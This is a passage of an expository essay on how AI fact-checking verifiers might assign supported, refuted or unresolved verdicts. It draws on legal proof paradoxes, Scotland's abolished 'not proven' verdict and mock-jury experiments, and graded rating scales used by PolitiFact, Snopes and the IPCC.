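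The rule depends only on which side of each limit a claim's probability falls. With c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same ruling. But the estimate must be on the correct side, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which it says never happens in practice. Suppose a verifier gives a batch of claims a probability of 0.9, but only 80% of them are true. Passing each claim then results in an average loss of 2, twice the loss from withholding it, although the verifier's estimate implied that the two losses would be equal.

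One remedy is to set the limits by testing the verifier on claims whose truth is known. If claims that it scores at 0.97 turn out to be true 90% of the time, 0.97 is the right limit for passing claims under a 90% standard. The limit for rejection needs its own test, because a verifier may be overconfident about true claims but not about false ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class do better. For developers who cannot quantify the loss from withholding a verdict, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that caps the share of refusals and minimizes the loss from errors within that cap. For a verifier, the cap sets a minimum coverage, which is the share of claims on which it rules.

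### The proof paradoxes

Even with perfect probabilities, the rule can pass a claim that nobody has seen any evidence for. In the earlier example of a minor scholar's birthplace, a search that found nothing lowered the probability only from 80% to 78%. With a = 4 and w = 1, the verifier passes any claim with a probability of at least 75%, so it would mark the birthplace "supported" based only on the model's track record.

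Philosophers of law have argued about cases like this since the 1970s. In one, a thousand people attend a rodeo but only 499 pay, and there are no paper tickets or witnesses to show who did. The organizers sue a spectator picked at random. The probability that this person sneaked in is 50.1%, which is enough for a preponderance of the evidence, yet it seems absurd for the organizers to win. In another, a bus runs down a colour-blind woman in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses and Red Bus owns the rest. Few people think the 80% figure should be enough to make Blue Bus pay, although courts accept witnesses who may be less than 80% reliable.

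Some legal probabilists accept verdicts based on bare statistics and think the intuition against them is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can cite research showing that eyewitnesses are often wrong, and argue that courts would make fewer mistakes overall if they trusted statistics more. A verifier built on this view would use its prior knowledge freely, which may be reasonable for a single low-stakes claim. But it would be unsuitable for measuring a model, because the verifier in the birthplace example would pass every claim of that type, including the 20% that are false, and report that the model makes no errors. A similar legal argument against verdicts based on bare statistics is that they treat people the same whether they obeyed the law or broke it, so they give nobody a further reason to obey it.

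Others think the probability in these cases is lower than it looks. If the woman's lawyers offer only a market share, a court may wonder why they have no timetable or driver's log, and lower the probability because that evidence is missing. A verifier can do the same by searching before it relies on what it already knows, and lowering the probability when a true claim should have left a trace that the search didn't find. This argument works less well for the rodeo or the train story, where no one is at fault for the lack of evidence.

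It is also unclear which statistic to use. The spectator belongs to the group of people at the rodeo, but perhaps also to the group who have never trespassed. A model that is right about 80% of birthplaces overall may be right about 95% for famous people and 50% for obscure ones. A verifier that relies on track records should at least use the narrowest group for which it has reliable figures. Critics reply that this problem affects all evidence, because judging a witness also means deciding which other witnesses to compare them with.

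Another response is to ask whether the evidence would have been different if the claim were false. The rodeo figures would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid, so on this view they have no value as evidence against the spectator. Others conclude that the figures have some value, or that nobody can say how much. *Just Probabilities* (Lee-Stronach, 2023) defends probability thresholds but argues that finding the right probability takes more than statistics. It builds on a causal analysis of legal evidence that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986.

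This question is harder to answer for a language model's memory than for a head count at a rodeo. If the training data included the engineering survey of Ellenby Bridge, the model's belief that the frame is wrought iron depends on the facts about that bridge, like the memory of a witness who has forgotten where they learned something. But the belief could also be a generalization about old bridges, and generalizations go wrong when a claim is unusual. Most builders of large bridges had moved to steel by the 1890s, so a verifier with information about the period but not the bridge might give claim 3 a probability of 0.15 and reject it, although it is true.

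The probability alone does not show which kind of belief produced it. A developer could get some idea by asking the verifier about an invented bridge of the same age. If its confidence hardly changes, it was probably generalizing. Memory is also less reliable as a check when the verifier and the model that wrote the answer learned from much the same text. Both may have picked up the same error, so their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is correct.

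### The weight of evidence

In the 1920s, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim, which depends on which way the evidence points, from its weight, which depends on how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Suppose a model gives an opening date for Ellenby Bridge, and one verifier puts the probability that it is right at 0.9 because nine in ten of the model's dates are right. Another reads the newspaper report of the opening, allows for a misprint or a mix-up with another bridge, and also arrives at 0.9. A threshold on probability alone treats the two estimates the same, even though the second has more weight.

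Legal scholars have tried to capture the difference by asking how easily new evidence would change a probability. In a third well-known puzzle, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nothing shows which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty. But if a single witness said that a certain prisoner stood aside, that prisoner's probability of guilt should fall a long way, and perhaps a verdict shouldn't rest on a probability that changes so easily. The objection is that more evidence could turn up in every case. And if it were certain that no witness would come forward, the 99% would be stable, yet convicting a prisoner on it would seem no fairer.

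Legal probabilists can also keep the cost rule and use weight to decide when to stop searching. With a = 10, passing a claim at 0.9 has an expected cost of 1. If the 0.9 rests only on a track record and a search would settle the question, the verifier should search as long as doing so costs less than 1. A verifier that is also at 0.9 but has already read everything available should rule, because another search would only find the same documents.

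The two approaches still disagree when there is no more evidence to find. A strict probabilist would then rule on the probability alone, while someone who cares about evidential weight would withhold a verdict. I expect withholding to be right for verdicts that people will read, since readers take "supported" to mean that somebody found support.

The definition of the verdict supports the same conclusion. It requires evidence that meets a standard, and a model's track record is evidence about the model more than about the bridge.

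A claim can have a low probability even when there is little evidence against it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen objected in 1977 that if a claim has a low probability, its opposite must have a high one, even when there is hardly any evidence about either. A rumour that a suspect spent the night in a bar is weak evidence that they did, not strong evidence that they didn't. The usual reply is to look at how far the evidence moved the probability instead of where it ended up. The rumour raises the probability slightly, so if the result is still low, that is because it started low.

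This suggests adding a second condition to the cost rule. A verifier could rule only if the probability is past the limit and the evidence it found has clearly moved the probability in that direction. It could then no longer reject the wrought-iron frame merely for being unusual. It could still reject the report of a head of state's death when no newspaper carries it, because the lack of reports greatly lowers the probability. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* already has a rough form of this condition, since it cancels any ruling that no retrieved passage supports with enough confidence. The second condition reduces coverage, because the verifier will leave even common knowledge unresolved when a search fails.

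### What the AI should have known

An AI system may have good reason to make a claim that later proves false, or no reason to make one that happens to be true, so the system needs a separate verdict from the claim. Evans and colleagues propose judging the system by whether it avoids "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognized this when the statement was made.

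To judge how likely a statement is to be false, evaluators use everything known at the time of the evaluation, including facts that came to light after the statement was made. To judge negligence, they consider only what the system could easily have found out when it made the statement, plus anything its developer or owner should have given it. They compare the system with other AI systems and ignore its own capability, since companies could otherwise escape blame by releasing weak systems. For example, if a system that sells hats tells customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, the statement is negligent if almost all similar systems would have been more accurate or said that they didn't know.

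The acceptable chance that a statement is false depends on the context and on how confident the statement sounds. A statement that is probably true can still be unacceptable if it implies much more certainty than the evidence allows. For questions that evaluators cannot settle, such as how a minimum wage affects employment, Evans and colleagues suggest treating overconfident statements as negligent and allowing suitably cautious ones.

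A claim can therefore be unresolved even when stating it without qualification was plainly wrong. The Ellenby answer gives the death toll as eleven workers. If the builder's records were easy to find, most systems would have noticed the conflict, and the unqualified statement is negligent whichever figure is right. It would have been acceptable to write, "A newspaper reported eleven deaths, but the builder recorded four." Likewise, the answer could have left out the train story or presented it as unconfirmed.

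A statement can include a probability and still be overconfident. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that says it has considered all the relevant evidence and that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. The system expresses doubt about God's existence, but suggests that no further evidence would change its estimate. In Keynes's terms, it is overconfident about the weight of the evidence behind that estimate.

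Later evidence can change the verdict on a claim without changing the judgement of the system that made it. If the newspaper report of the 1894 opening turned out to be a forgery that no AI system could have detected, claim 4 would become refuted, but the system would not have been negligent. It is less clear what to do if a letter turns up that confirms the train story. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could, where feasible, reverse a penalty if the statement proves true. That avoids discouraging other systems from repeating a fact, but it also removes the penalty for a lucky guess. A developer who wants to discourage guessing could correct the verdict on the claim and keep the mark against the original statement.

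Comparison with other systems is also unreliable when they have all learned the same false anecdote, because none would do better and so none would count as negligent. Evaluators could train a separate comparison system, though Evans and colleagues expect this to be expensive across many subjects. A harder problem arises when an AI system is more capable in a subject than the people and tools that check it. A claim may then stay unresolved only because the evaluators cannot follow the evidence. Penalizing such claims could deprive users of correct information, but allowing them would let the system make false claims without penalty.

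## What Scotland's not proven verdict shows about a third verdict

For almost three centuries, Scottish juries could return a verdict of "guilty", "not guilty" or "not proven". "Not proven" was an acquittal with the same legal effect as "not guilty". No statute defined it, and judges did not explain it to juries. The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish it in 2025, after a long debate that prompted several experiments. In these experiments, some people judged a case with the "not proven" verdict available and others judged the same case without it.

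### A verdict that arose by accident

*Beyond Doubt* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022) traces the verdict to a seventeenth-century change in procedure. Juries stopped ruling on guilt and instead declared whether each alleged fact was proven or not proven. The judge then decided from those answers whether to convict. In 1728 the trial of Carnegie of Finhaven re-established the jury's right to return "not guilty", but juries kept using "not proven" as a second way to acquit. "Not proven" therefore began as a label for a single statement, much like "unresolved" in fact-checking, and only later became a verdict on a whole case.

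Modern judges told juries that there were two verdicts of acquittal and that it made no difference which one they chose. The appeal court warned judges that trying to explain the difference was "highly dangerous". Juries still often chose not proven. In the late nineteenth century it made up as many as three-quarters of acquittals. Between 2015 and 2020 it made up 30.5% of acquittals by juries and 14.7% of acquittals in less serious cases, which judges or lay justices decide without a jury.

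### The case for and against it

Defenders of "not proven" thought it was a more truthful way to acquit than "not guilty". In Scottish Legal News' *Case against Scotland's third verdict not proven, say QCs*, a senior lawyer argues that a jury has to decide only whether the prosecution has proved its charge, so the possible answers are "proven" and "not proven". Lord McCluskey, a judge, gave the example of a rape trial in which the jury fully believes the woman but lacks the second source of evidence that Scots law requires. "Not guilty" might suggest that the jury thought she was lying, while "not proven" would show only that the evidence fell short.

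They also saw it as a safeguard, because a jury that suspects the accused but has weak evidence might convict if the only alternative is "not guilty". Scottish Legal News' *Lawyers oppose abolition of 'not proven' verdict* describes a survey of legal professionals in which 45 respondents (60%) wanted to keep the verdict and 25 wanted to abolish it. When Parliament voted for abolition, the Law Society of Scotland said it was "disappointed" that the final legislation did not reflect its "serious concerns". STV News' *Rape survivor welcomes Holyrood vote to scrap 'damaging' not proven verdict* also quotes lawyers warning of more miscarriages of justice.

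S. L. Bray argued for bringing the verdict into American law in a 2005 article, *Not Proven: Introducing a Third Verdict*. Chalmers and colleagues cite the article for three points: a third verdict would tell employers and others more about an acquitted person, the stigma is not unique to "not proven" because acquitted people can remain under suspicion in a two-verdict system too, and jurors like to have a compromise available. The first point assumes that employers would know what the verdict meant, which was far from certain even in Scotland.

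Critics objected that an acquittal should not leave a person under suspicion. The judge Lord Cockburn wrote in 1846 that the not proven verdict was incompatible with the presumption of innocence and unfairly stigmatized people whose guilt the prosecution had failed to prove. Chalmers and colleagues agree, but they argue this point from principle and acknowledge that there is little good evidence on how acquitted people have experienced the verdict.

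Victims' groups, especially Rape Crisis Scotland, argued that the verdict let juries avoid a hard decision and left complainants without closure. Munro held ten interviews and a focus group of five with people whose cases, mostly of rape, had ended in "not proven". All of them wanted the verdict abolished. Some had found comfort in the idea that the jury had partly believed them, but it faded when they saw that the verdict changed nothing for the accused. One compared the verdict to scoring 49% in a test with a pass mark of 50%, and would rather have scored 10%. Several had asked prosecutors what the verdict meant and received no useful answer.

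The law left "not proven" undefined. A definition might have cleared up the confusion, but it would have made the stigma worse. The obvious definition was that "not guilty" means the jury believes the accused is innocent, while "not proven" means only that the evidence fell short. Chalmers and colleagues object that the law itself would then cast suspicion on people it had acquitted.

The Scottish Government took up most of these criticisms. In its *Abolition of not proven verdict*, Justice Secretary Angela Constance calls the verdict widely misunderstood and points to its lack of a statutory definition, its effect on complainants and the lingering stigma for the accused. The bill passed on 17 September 2025 by 71 votes to 46, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Scottish Parliament* (2025). It became law as the Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025, which abolished the verdict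 in all new criminal trials from 1 January 2026.

From the same date, a conviction has required the votes of at least ten of the 15 jurors (two-thirds), up from a simple majority of eight. The Scottish Government's factsheet on the proposals, *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Bill*, explains that research suggested jurors might be more likely to convict with only two verdicts, so the government wanted to require a larger majority to keep the system balanced. Nobody has tested the two changes together. Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2025) write in an updated summary, also called *Beyond doubt*, that no experiment or practice elsewhere provides direct evidence about the new majority rule. They add that Rape Crisis Scotland fears the rule will make rape convictions harder to obtain.

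### What mock juries did with the third verdict

The law restricts what researchers may ask real jurors about their deliberations, so the evidence comes from mock trials. The largest experiment is the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, published in 2019. Its 64 juries (863 jurors) each watched an hour-long film of a rape or assault trial and then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. Half the juries could choose from three verdicts and the other half from two. The researchers also varied the size of the jury and the majority it needed. They balanced the trial evidence so that juries would discuss "not proven".

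The jurors disagreed about what the verdict was for. Chalmers and colleagues, who were on the research team, report that 70% thought a jury should return "not proven" if it believes the accused is guilty but the evidence doesn't prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Another 12% would have used "not guilty" in that situation. Only 7% said that either verdict would do, which is what judges told real juries.

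During deliberations, some jurors also took "not proven" to mean that the evidence favoured neither side, and others thought it meant that the accused had failed to prove their innocence, which the law never requires. One juror left the room to ask whether "not proven" was the right verdict when six jurors were for "guilty" and six for "not guilty". Some thought, wrongly, that the prosecution could retry the accused after "not proven" if new evidence appeared, but not after "not guilty".

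Juries with three verdicts almost stopped using "not guilty". Of the 32 such juries, 26 acquitted, and 24 of those chose "not proven". Four convicted, compared with three of the 32 juries with two verdicts. These numbers are too small to reveal anything but a very large effect on convictions. The individual jurors' own preferences are more informative, and the table compares them with a smaller experiment by Curley, Munro and colleagues (2022), in *Proven and not proven*. (This is James Munro, a psychologist, not the law professor Vanessa Munro.)

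| Experiment | Verdicts available | For conviction | For "not guilty" | For "not proven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish jury research, after deliberation | Three | 22% | 14% | 65% |
| Scottish jury research, after deliberation | Guilty, not guilty | 31% | 69% | – |
| Curley and colleagues, murder trial | Three | 35% | 5% | 59% |
| Curley and colleagues, murder trial | Guilty, not guilty | 59% | 41% | – |
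| Curley and colleagues, murder trial | Proven, not proven | 29% | – | 71% |

In the larger study, support for "guilty" was 9 percentage points higher without the third verdict, and support for "not guilty" was 55 points higher. If removing "not proven" affected only the people who would have chosen it, about one in seven of them moved to "guilty" and the rest to "not guilty". The same calculation for the murder trial suggests that about four in ten moved to "guilty". Both figures are rough because each experiment compared different groups of jurors, but they suggest that "not proven" votes don't turn into convictions at a fixed rate.

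The Scottish Government's study found a statistically significant effect on convictions only for the assault trial, where 13% of jurors with three verdicts available favoured "guilty", compared with 25% of those with two. For the rape trial, the figures were 30% and 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* (Jackson, Curley and colleagues, 2024) pooled 1,778 individual verdicts from ten mock trials to get a more reliable estimate. Jurors voted to convict in 39% of cases with two verdicts and 29% with three. After allowing for differences between the trials, Jackson and colleagues estimate that the third verdict lowered the odds of a vote to convict by about 41%, and the odds of a vote for "not guilty" by 88%.

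The effect of a third verdict may also depend on the strength of the evidence. An experiment by Hope and others in 2008, which the Scottish Government's study reviews, used three versions of an assault case that differed in how strong the evidence was. The number of verdicts available was associated with jurors' choices only when the evidence was moderately strong. One would expect a third verdict to matter most in such cases, because strong or weak evidence leaves less room for doubt.

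In law, none of this should happen, because a juror with a reasonable doubt should acquit whether there is one verdict of acquittal or two. One explanation is that "not proven" offers a compromise to jurors who find both other verdicts too strong. Another is that the word "proven" draws attention to gaps in the prosecution's case.

Curley and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by showing 227 participants a staged murder trial online. One group could choose only "proven" or "not proven". This group convicted no more often than the group with three verdicts, and much less often than the group with "guilty" and "not guilty". If the compromise explained everything, removing the middle option should have raised convictions. The wording therefore seems to matter as well as the number of verdicts.

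A later experiment on rape trials suggests the opposite. Glasgow Caledonian University's *Psychology lecturer and researcher examines rape myths on juror verdicts* reports that convictions were highest when jurors chose between "proven" and "not proven", after accounting for their false beliefs about rape. The effect of the wording may depend on the type of case.

Some lawyers and academics doubt that mock juries are a good guide to real ones. Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths* describes work at University College London that questions their value. Lorimer's *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* reports that the legal group JUSTICE Scotland opposed using the 2019 findings to change the system. The balanced evidence in the mock trials made "not proven" more popular than in real Scottish courts, where it accounted for 17% of acquittals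 in 2017–18. But the artificial setting is less of a problem for a comparison with fact-checking, because the people who label claims for datasets don't have a defendant in front of them either.

The experiments suggest that the not proven verdict reduced votes to convict, but nobody can tell whether the missing convictions would have been wrongful, so the experiments can't show whether the verdict protected innocent people. With a verifier, by contrast, a developer can test it on claims whose truth is known and count how many wrong rulings the third verdict prevents.

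### How far the comparison with fact-checking holds

A third label without a definition is likely to cause the same confusion over its meaning. A fact-checker can define "unresolved" and give a reason each time it uses the label. This was much harder for a Scottish court because it had to protect the accused's presumption of innocence, which doesn't apply to a claim.

An "unresolved" verdict may still harm the person a claim is about. Suppose an AI answer says that a named council official took a bribe, and a search finds nothing. Calling the claim "unresolved" could leave the official under the same kind of suspicion as a "not proven" verdict. It would be fairer to report that the search found no source for the allegation, and better still for the AI to leave the allegation out of its answer.

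The shift in the other two verdicts should also carry over to fact-checking, where it can be what the designer wants. With the penalties used earlier for the history of a bridge, a verifier with two verdicts passes claims with a probability at or above 0.67 and rejects the rest. A verifier with three verdicts passes claims at or above 0.9, rejects those at or below 0.2, and leaves the others unresolved. Adding the third verdict moves a claim at 0.8 from "supported" to "unresolved", and one at 0.5 from "refuted" to "unresolved". Scottish jurors had no such reason to change their standard, since "not guilty" and "not proven" both set the accused free.

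Comparing verifiers that use different sets of labels is therefore risky. A verifier with three verdicts may report fewer refuted claims than one with two, even if both have the same evidence and estimate the same probabilities. A developer also can't turn three-label results into two-label ones by moving every unresolved claim to the same side. The mock jurors' votes went to both sides, in proportions that differed between the two experiments. If a project needs two-label verdicts, judging the claims again under those labels is safer.

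The proven/not proven experiment is also relevant to tools that label claims "supported" or "unsupported" instead of "true" or "false". Both pairs have two options, but "unsupported", like "not proven", describes the state of the evidence, so a verifier might label the same claim differently under each pair. Mock jurors' verdicts are weak evidence of how a language model would behave, so developers would need to test this on their own verifier.

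Scotland's verdicts differ from fact-checking verdicts in their effect. "Not guilty" and "not proven" led to the same outcome, so choosing between them could only send a message, which complainants often did not understand as jurors intended. In fact-checking, a refuted claim, such as the one that Ellenby Bridge is the longest on its river, normally needs correcting, while an unresolved one, such as the story about the sketch on the train, needs a source or should be removed. But if a system gives both verdicts the same score and the same warning, they lead to the same outcome, as they did in Scotland.

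The burden of proof also differs. Scottish prosecutors had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, so "not proven" was legally an acquittal, regardless of how jurors saw it. A fact-checker that places the burden on neither side has a middle verdict. If it instead rejects every claim that lacks support, as ProClaim does after a thorough search, the outcome is closer to a Scottish acquittal.

A trial also has to end. Since 2011, Scottish prosecutors have been able to apply to retry an acquitted person in limited circumstances, and the rules were the same for not guilty and not proven verdicts. The jurors who thought that "not proven" left the case open were wrong about the law, but their description fits an unresolved claim well, because a verifier can change its verdict when new evidence appears.

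This weakens the objection about closure if readers learn what is missing. The complainants Munro interviewed could not find out why the jury chose "not proven", because Scottish juries give no reasons. A verifier that leaves the Ellenby death toll unresolved can show readers both records and list what would settle the matter.

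## Choosing how many grades to use and what they measure

Scottish juries had three verdicts, and PolitiFact, an American website that checks politicians' statements, has six, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A graded verdict, which is either a number or a step on a scale of more than three steps, can show that a claim is nearly right or that the evidence for it is nearly good enough. If one scale measures both, readers can't tell which one a middle grade refers to.

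### Three things a grade can measure

A grade can measure how much of a claim is right, how probable it is that the claim is right, or how good the evidence is. Three statements about Ellenby Bridge show that a claim can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

The first statement is "Ellenby Bridge opened in 1894 and is the longest bridge on the River Sarn." The evidence supports the date but refutes the claim that the bridge is the longest. Half of the statement is right, but the whole is almost certainly false, so "half true" doesn't mean "50% likely to be true".

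Suppose the mayor and Ada Morrell drew lots to decide who would cross the new bridge first. The council's minutes describe a fair draw, but the page with the result is missing. If an AI answer says the mayor crossed first, the claim is 50% likely to be true, and that figure is based on a good record of the draw. But the claim isn't half true, because the mayor either crossed first or didn't.

The third example is the story that Morrell drew the first sketch on a train. A verifier that has to give a probability might give 50% here too, but only because it found no evidence either way. A single letter about the sketch could move that probability most of the way to 0% or 100%.

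| Claim | How much is right | Probability that all of it is right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1894 and is the longest on the Sarn | Half | Close to 0 | Strong |
| The mayor crossed first | All or nothing | 50% | A good record of the odds, none of the result |
| Morrell drew the first sketch on a train | All or nothing | No figure with any basis | None |

Checkers of AI answers need the first kind of grade less than journalists do, because they split answers into claims before judging them. Splitting turns the first statement into one supported claim and one refuted claim, which is more informative than "half true". It doesn't help with a figure that is slightly off, such as a length of 212 metres when the survey gives 209. It also doesn't help with a claim that is accurate but misleading, such as the earlier one that Alice has never lost an election, when nobody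 has ever stood against her.

### The scales that fact-checkers use

PolitiFact's scale mainly grades how much of a statement is right. In *Behind the Meter*, Adair (2007) justified the scale by arguing that truth in politics is not black and white, and that a statement can be half true without being false. The six steps, as Adair (2013) defines them in *Principles of PolitiFact*, also account for missing context. A "Half True" statement is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context. The lowest step, "Pants on Fire", adds a different quality, because the statement must be ridiculous as well as inaccurate.

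PolitiFact's scale has no rating for missing evidence. Adair puts the burden of proof on the person who makes the statement, so a politician who can't back up a claim might receive a low rating even if nobody has shown it to be wrong. That may be fair to a politician who chose to make the claim, but the rating doesn't distinguish false claims from unsupported ones. ProClaim's "refute" verdict has the same weakness, because it also covers claims that a thorough search fails to substantiate.

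The fact-checking website Snopes has separate ratings for accuracy and for evidence. It goes beyond true and false because, according to its *Fact Check Ratings*, a one-word assessment of a complicated topic can mislead. Among the accuracy ratings, *Mixture* is for claims with significant elements of both truth and falsity, and *Mostly False* is for claims whose main elements are false although some details may be accurate. Among the evidence ratings, *Unproven* is for claims with inconclusive or self-contradictory evidence, and *Unfounded* is for claims for which an investigation found no demonstrable evidence. The Ellenby death toll would be *Unproven* and the train story *Unfounded*.

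These ratings work as categories but not as a scale from 1 to 5, because "Mixture" and "Unproven" would both tend to fall in the middle. The claim that combines the opening date with the false length record would then get the same 3 as the death toll, although the first needs a correction and the second needs better sources.

| Rating | Short definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact: True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | How much is right |
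| PolitiFact: Mostly True | Accurate but needs clarification or more information | How much is right, and context |
| PolitiFact: Half True | Partly accurate, with important omissions or missing context | How much is right, and context |
| PolitiFact: Mostly False | Some truth, but ignores critical facts | How much is right, and context |
| PolitiFact: False | Not accurate | How much is right, perhaps also missing proof |
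| PolitiFact: Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | How much is right, and absurdity |
| Snopes: Mixture | Significant truth and significant falsity | How much is right |
| Snopes: Mostly False | Main elements false, some details perhaps accurate | How much is right |
| Snopes: Unproven | Evidence inconclusive or self-contradictory | Evidence |
| Snopes: Unfounded | No demonstrable evidence found | Evidence |

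None of these ratings measures probability, but automated services do produce numbers that look like probabilities and can be hard to interpret. Lenz, an automated fact-checking service, rated the claim that India was not among the ten countries with the most beggars in April 2026 as "Mostly False 4/10". Its explanation calls the claim unverifiable because no authoritative ranking exists. The 4 could mean that the claim is 40% likely to be true, that it is less than half right, or that the evidence is poor.

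Unlike grades of accuracy, grades of evidence also go out of date. A local news outlet introduced an "Unfounded" ruling for statements that evidence can neither confirm nor disprove, and Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check* raises the question of what to do when evidence turns up later. The rating has to change, even though the statement's accuracy hasn't. A verifier should therefore date any verdict about the state of the evidence.

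### Separate terms for confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, rates probability and evidence on separate scales. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives seven terms for likelihood, each with a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
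|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy and prefer figures, such as 90–95%, when authors have enough information to give them.

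The other scale, confidence, has five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose a confidence level that reflects both grades, without using a formula. The guidance states that confidence is not a probability. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two grades and assign no confidence level.

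The guidance also links the two scales, in that authors should normally have high or very high confidence before they give a probability for an event. They must not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The claim that the mayor crossed first could be "about as likely as not" with high confidence, because the record of the draw is good. The train story would get no likelihood term, only a note that the evidence is limited.

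The IPCC has no scale for how much of a finding is right. It hardly needs one, because it writes its own findings and can narrow each sentence until it is willing to defend all of it. A fact-checker, however, has to judge a sentence someone else wrote. An AI system that checks its own draft before answering is closer to the IPCC's position, because it can correct 212 metres to 209 instead of grading the error.

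Experts don't always keep the two scales separate, however. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked IPCC authors what range of probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely". The IPCC authors gave wider ranges when the term came with medium confidence than when it came with high confidence, although the guidance assigns each term one range. The confidence level therefore changes how people read the likelihood term, even though it is sensible to widen a range when the evidence is weaker. Kause and colleagues also cite earlier interviews in which some IPCC authors treated the two scales as interchangeable.

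### How well people agree on grades

At PolitiFact, a reporter recommends a rating and a panel of three editors decides. According to PolitiFact's account for the American Press Institute, the editors sometimes disagree over adjacent ratings, such as half true and mostly true, or false and mostly false.

Brooks Jackson, a co-founder of FactCheck.org, criticized "inflexible rating systems" like PolitiFact's as too subjective. PolitiFact's founder accepts in *PolitiFact at 15* (Reporters' Lab, 2022) that reducing a complex fact-check to "Half True" is subjective, but argues that the research and the published method limit that subjectivity. The founder also calls the rating a service to people who won't read a 1,000-word article.

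When editors discuss a statement and then vote, their rating doesn't show how often they would have agreed on their own. Comparing how two organizations rated the same statement is a better test of agreement. In 2018, the political scientist Chloe Lim compared ratings from PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two organizations mostly agreed on plain truths and plain falsehoods, but agreed much less often on statements in between.

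An earlier dispute was about whether fact-checkers' verdicts deserve trust at all. Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in 2013 that fact-checkers treat statements containing several facts as if they were one, and present debatable judgements as facts. Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that fact-checkers who examine the same claims largely reach consistent verdicts. Both arguments can be right, because fact-checkers can easily agree on blatant falsehoods, and high overall agreement could hide poor agreement on the middle grades.

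The first part of the objection applies to PolitiFact's scale. Adair explains that PolitiFact rates a compound statement on its overall accuracy after examining the pieces. The rating definitions don't specify how much each piece should count, so two careful editors could agree on every fact and still choose different ratings.

Annotators sometimes disagree even when they have only a few labels and a long annotation guide. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026) reports that AVeriTeC's annotators reached a kappa of 0.619, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AVeriTeC's four labels don't form a scale of accuracy, so this figure can't be applied to PolitiFact's labels. It does suggest that a verifier isn't necessarily wrong when its verdict differs from one annotator's label.

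The IPCC guidance suggests that each member of a panel write down a judgement before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. For a team that labels claims, those first judgements would also provide the missing measure of agreement.

### What finer scales cost automated judges

Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of grades affects a language model's accuracy in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*. They collected 17,856 claims by public figures that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024, and merged "Pants on Fire" into "False" because they were interested only in truthfulness. That left five grades. For a three-grade version, they merged "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False". For a two-grade version, they also counted "Half True" as true.

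The models came from Meta's Llama 3 family and received up to ten web search results per claim. Sahitaj and colleagues excluded well-known fact-checking sites from the search so that the models couldn't simply find PolitiFact's answer. Each model judged every claim three times, and the majority verdict counted. These are the results for the best model, with search:

| Steps | Correct verdicts | Correct by guessing | Share of the gap closed |
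|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 73.4% | 50.1% | 47% |
| Three | 58.9% | 37.1% | 35% |
| Five | 40.5% | 21.3% | 24% |

The guessing column shows the expected score of someone who picks verdicts at random in the same proportions as PolitiFact. Guessing is harder with more steps, so a fall in the raw score is weak evidence that the model did worse. The last column adjusts for this by dividing the model's improvement over guessing by the largest possible improvement. This adjusted score also falls by about half between two steps and five, so the model was worse at fine distinctions even after allowing for guessing.

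A smaller model that Sahitaj and colleagues trained on PolitiFact's own ratings still got no more than 39% of five-step verdicts right. The models' explanations, however, were not measurably worse on an automated quality score with five steps than with two.

This scoring penalizes fine scales heavily, because it treats "Mostly True" as just as wrong as "False" when the correct rating is "True". A five-step verdict that is usually one step off might still be more useful than a two-step verdict. The experiment also had no "unresolved" option, so the models had to rate even the 667 claims for which the search found nothing. Some errors therefore probably reflect missing evidence more than confusion between grades.

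Models newer than the Llama 3 family also struggle with the claims PolitiFact has checked. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from four developers on more than 6,000 of these claims. Standard versions did poorly, and versions that reason before answering did little better. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online.

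### A comparison without an "abstain" option

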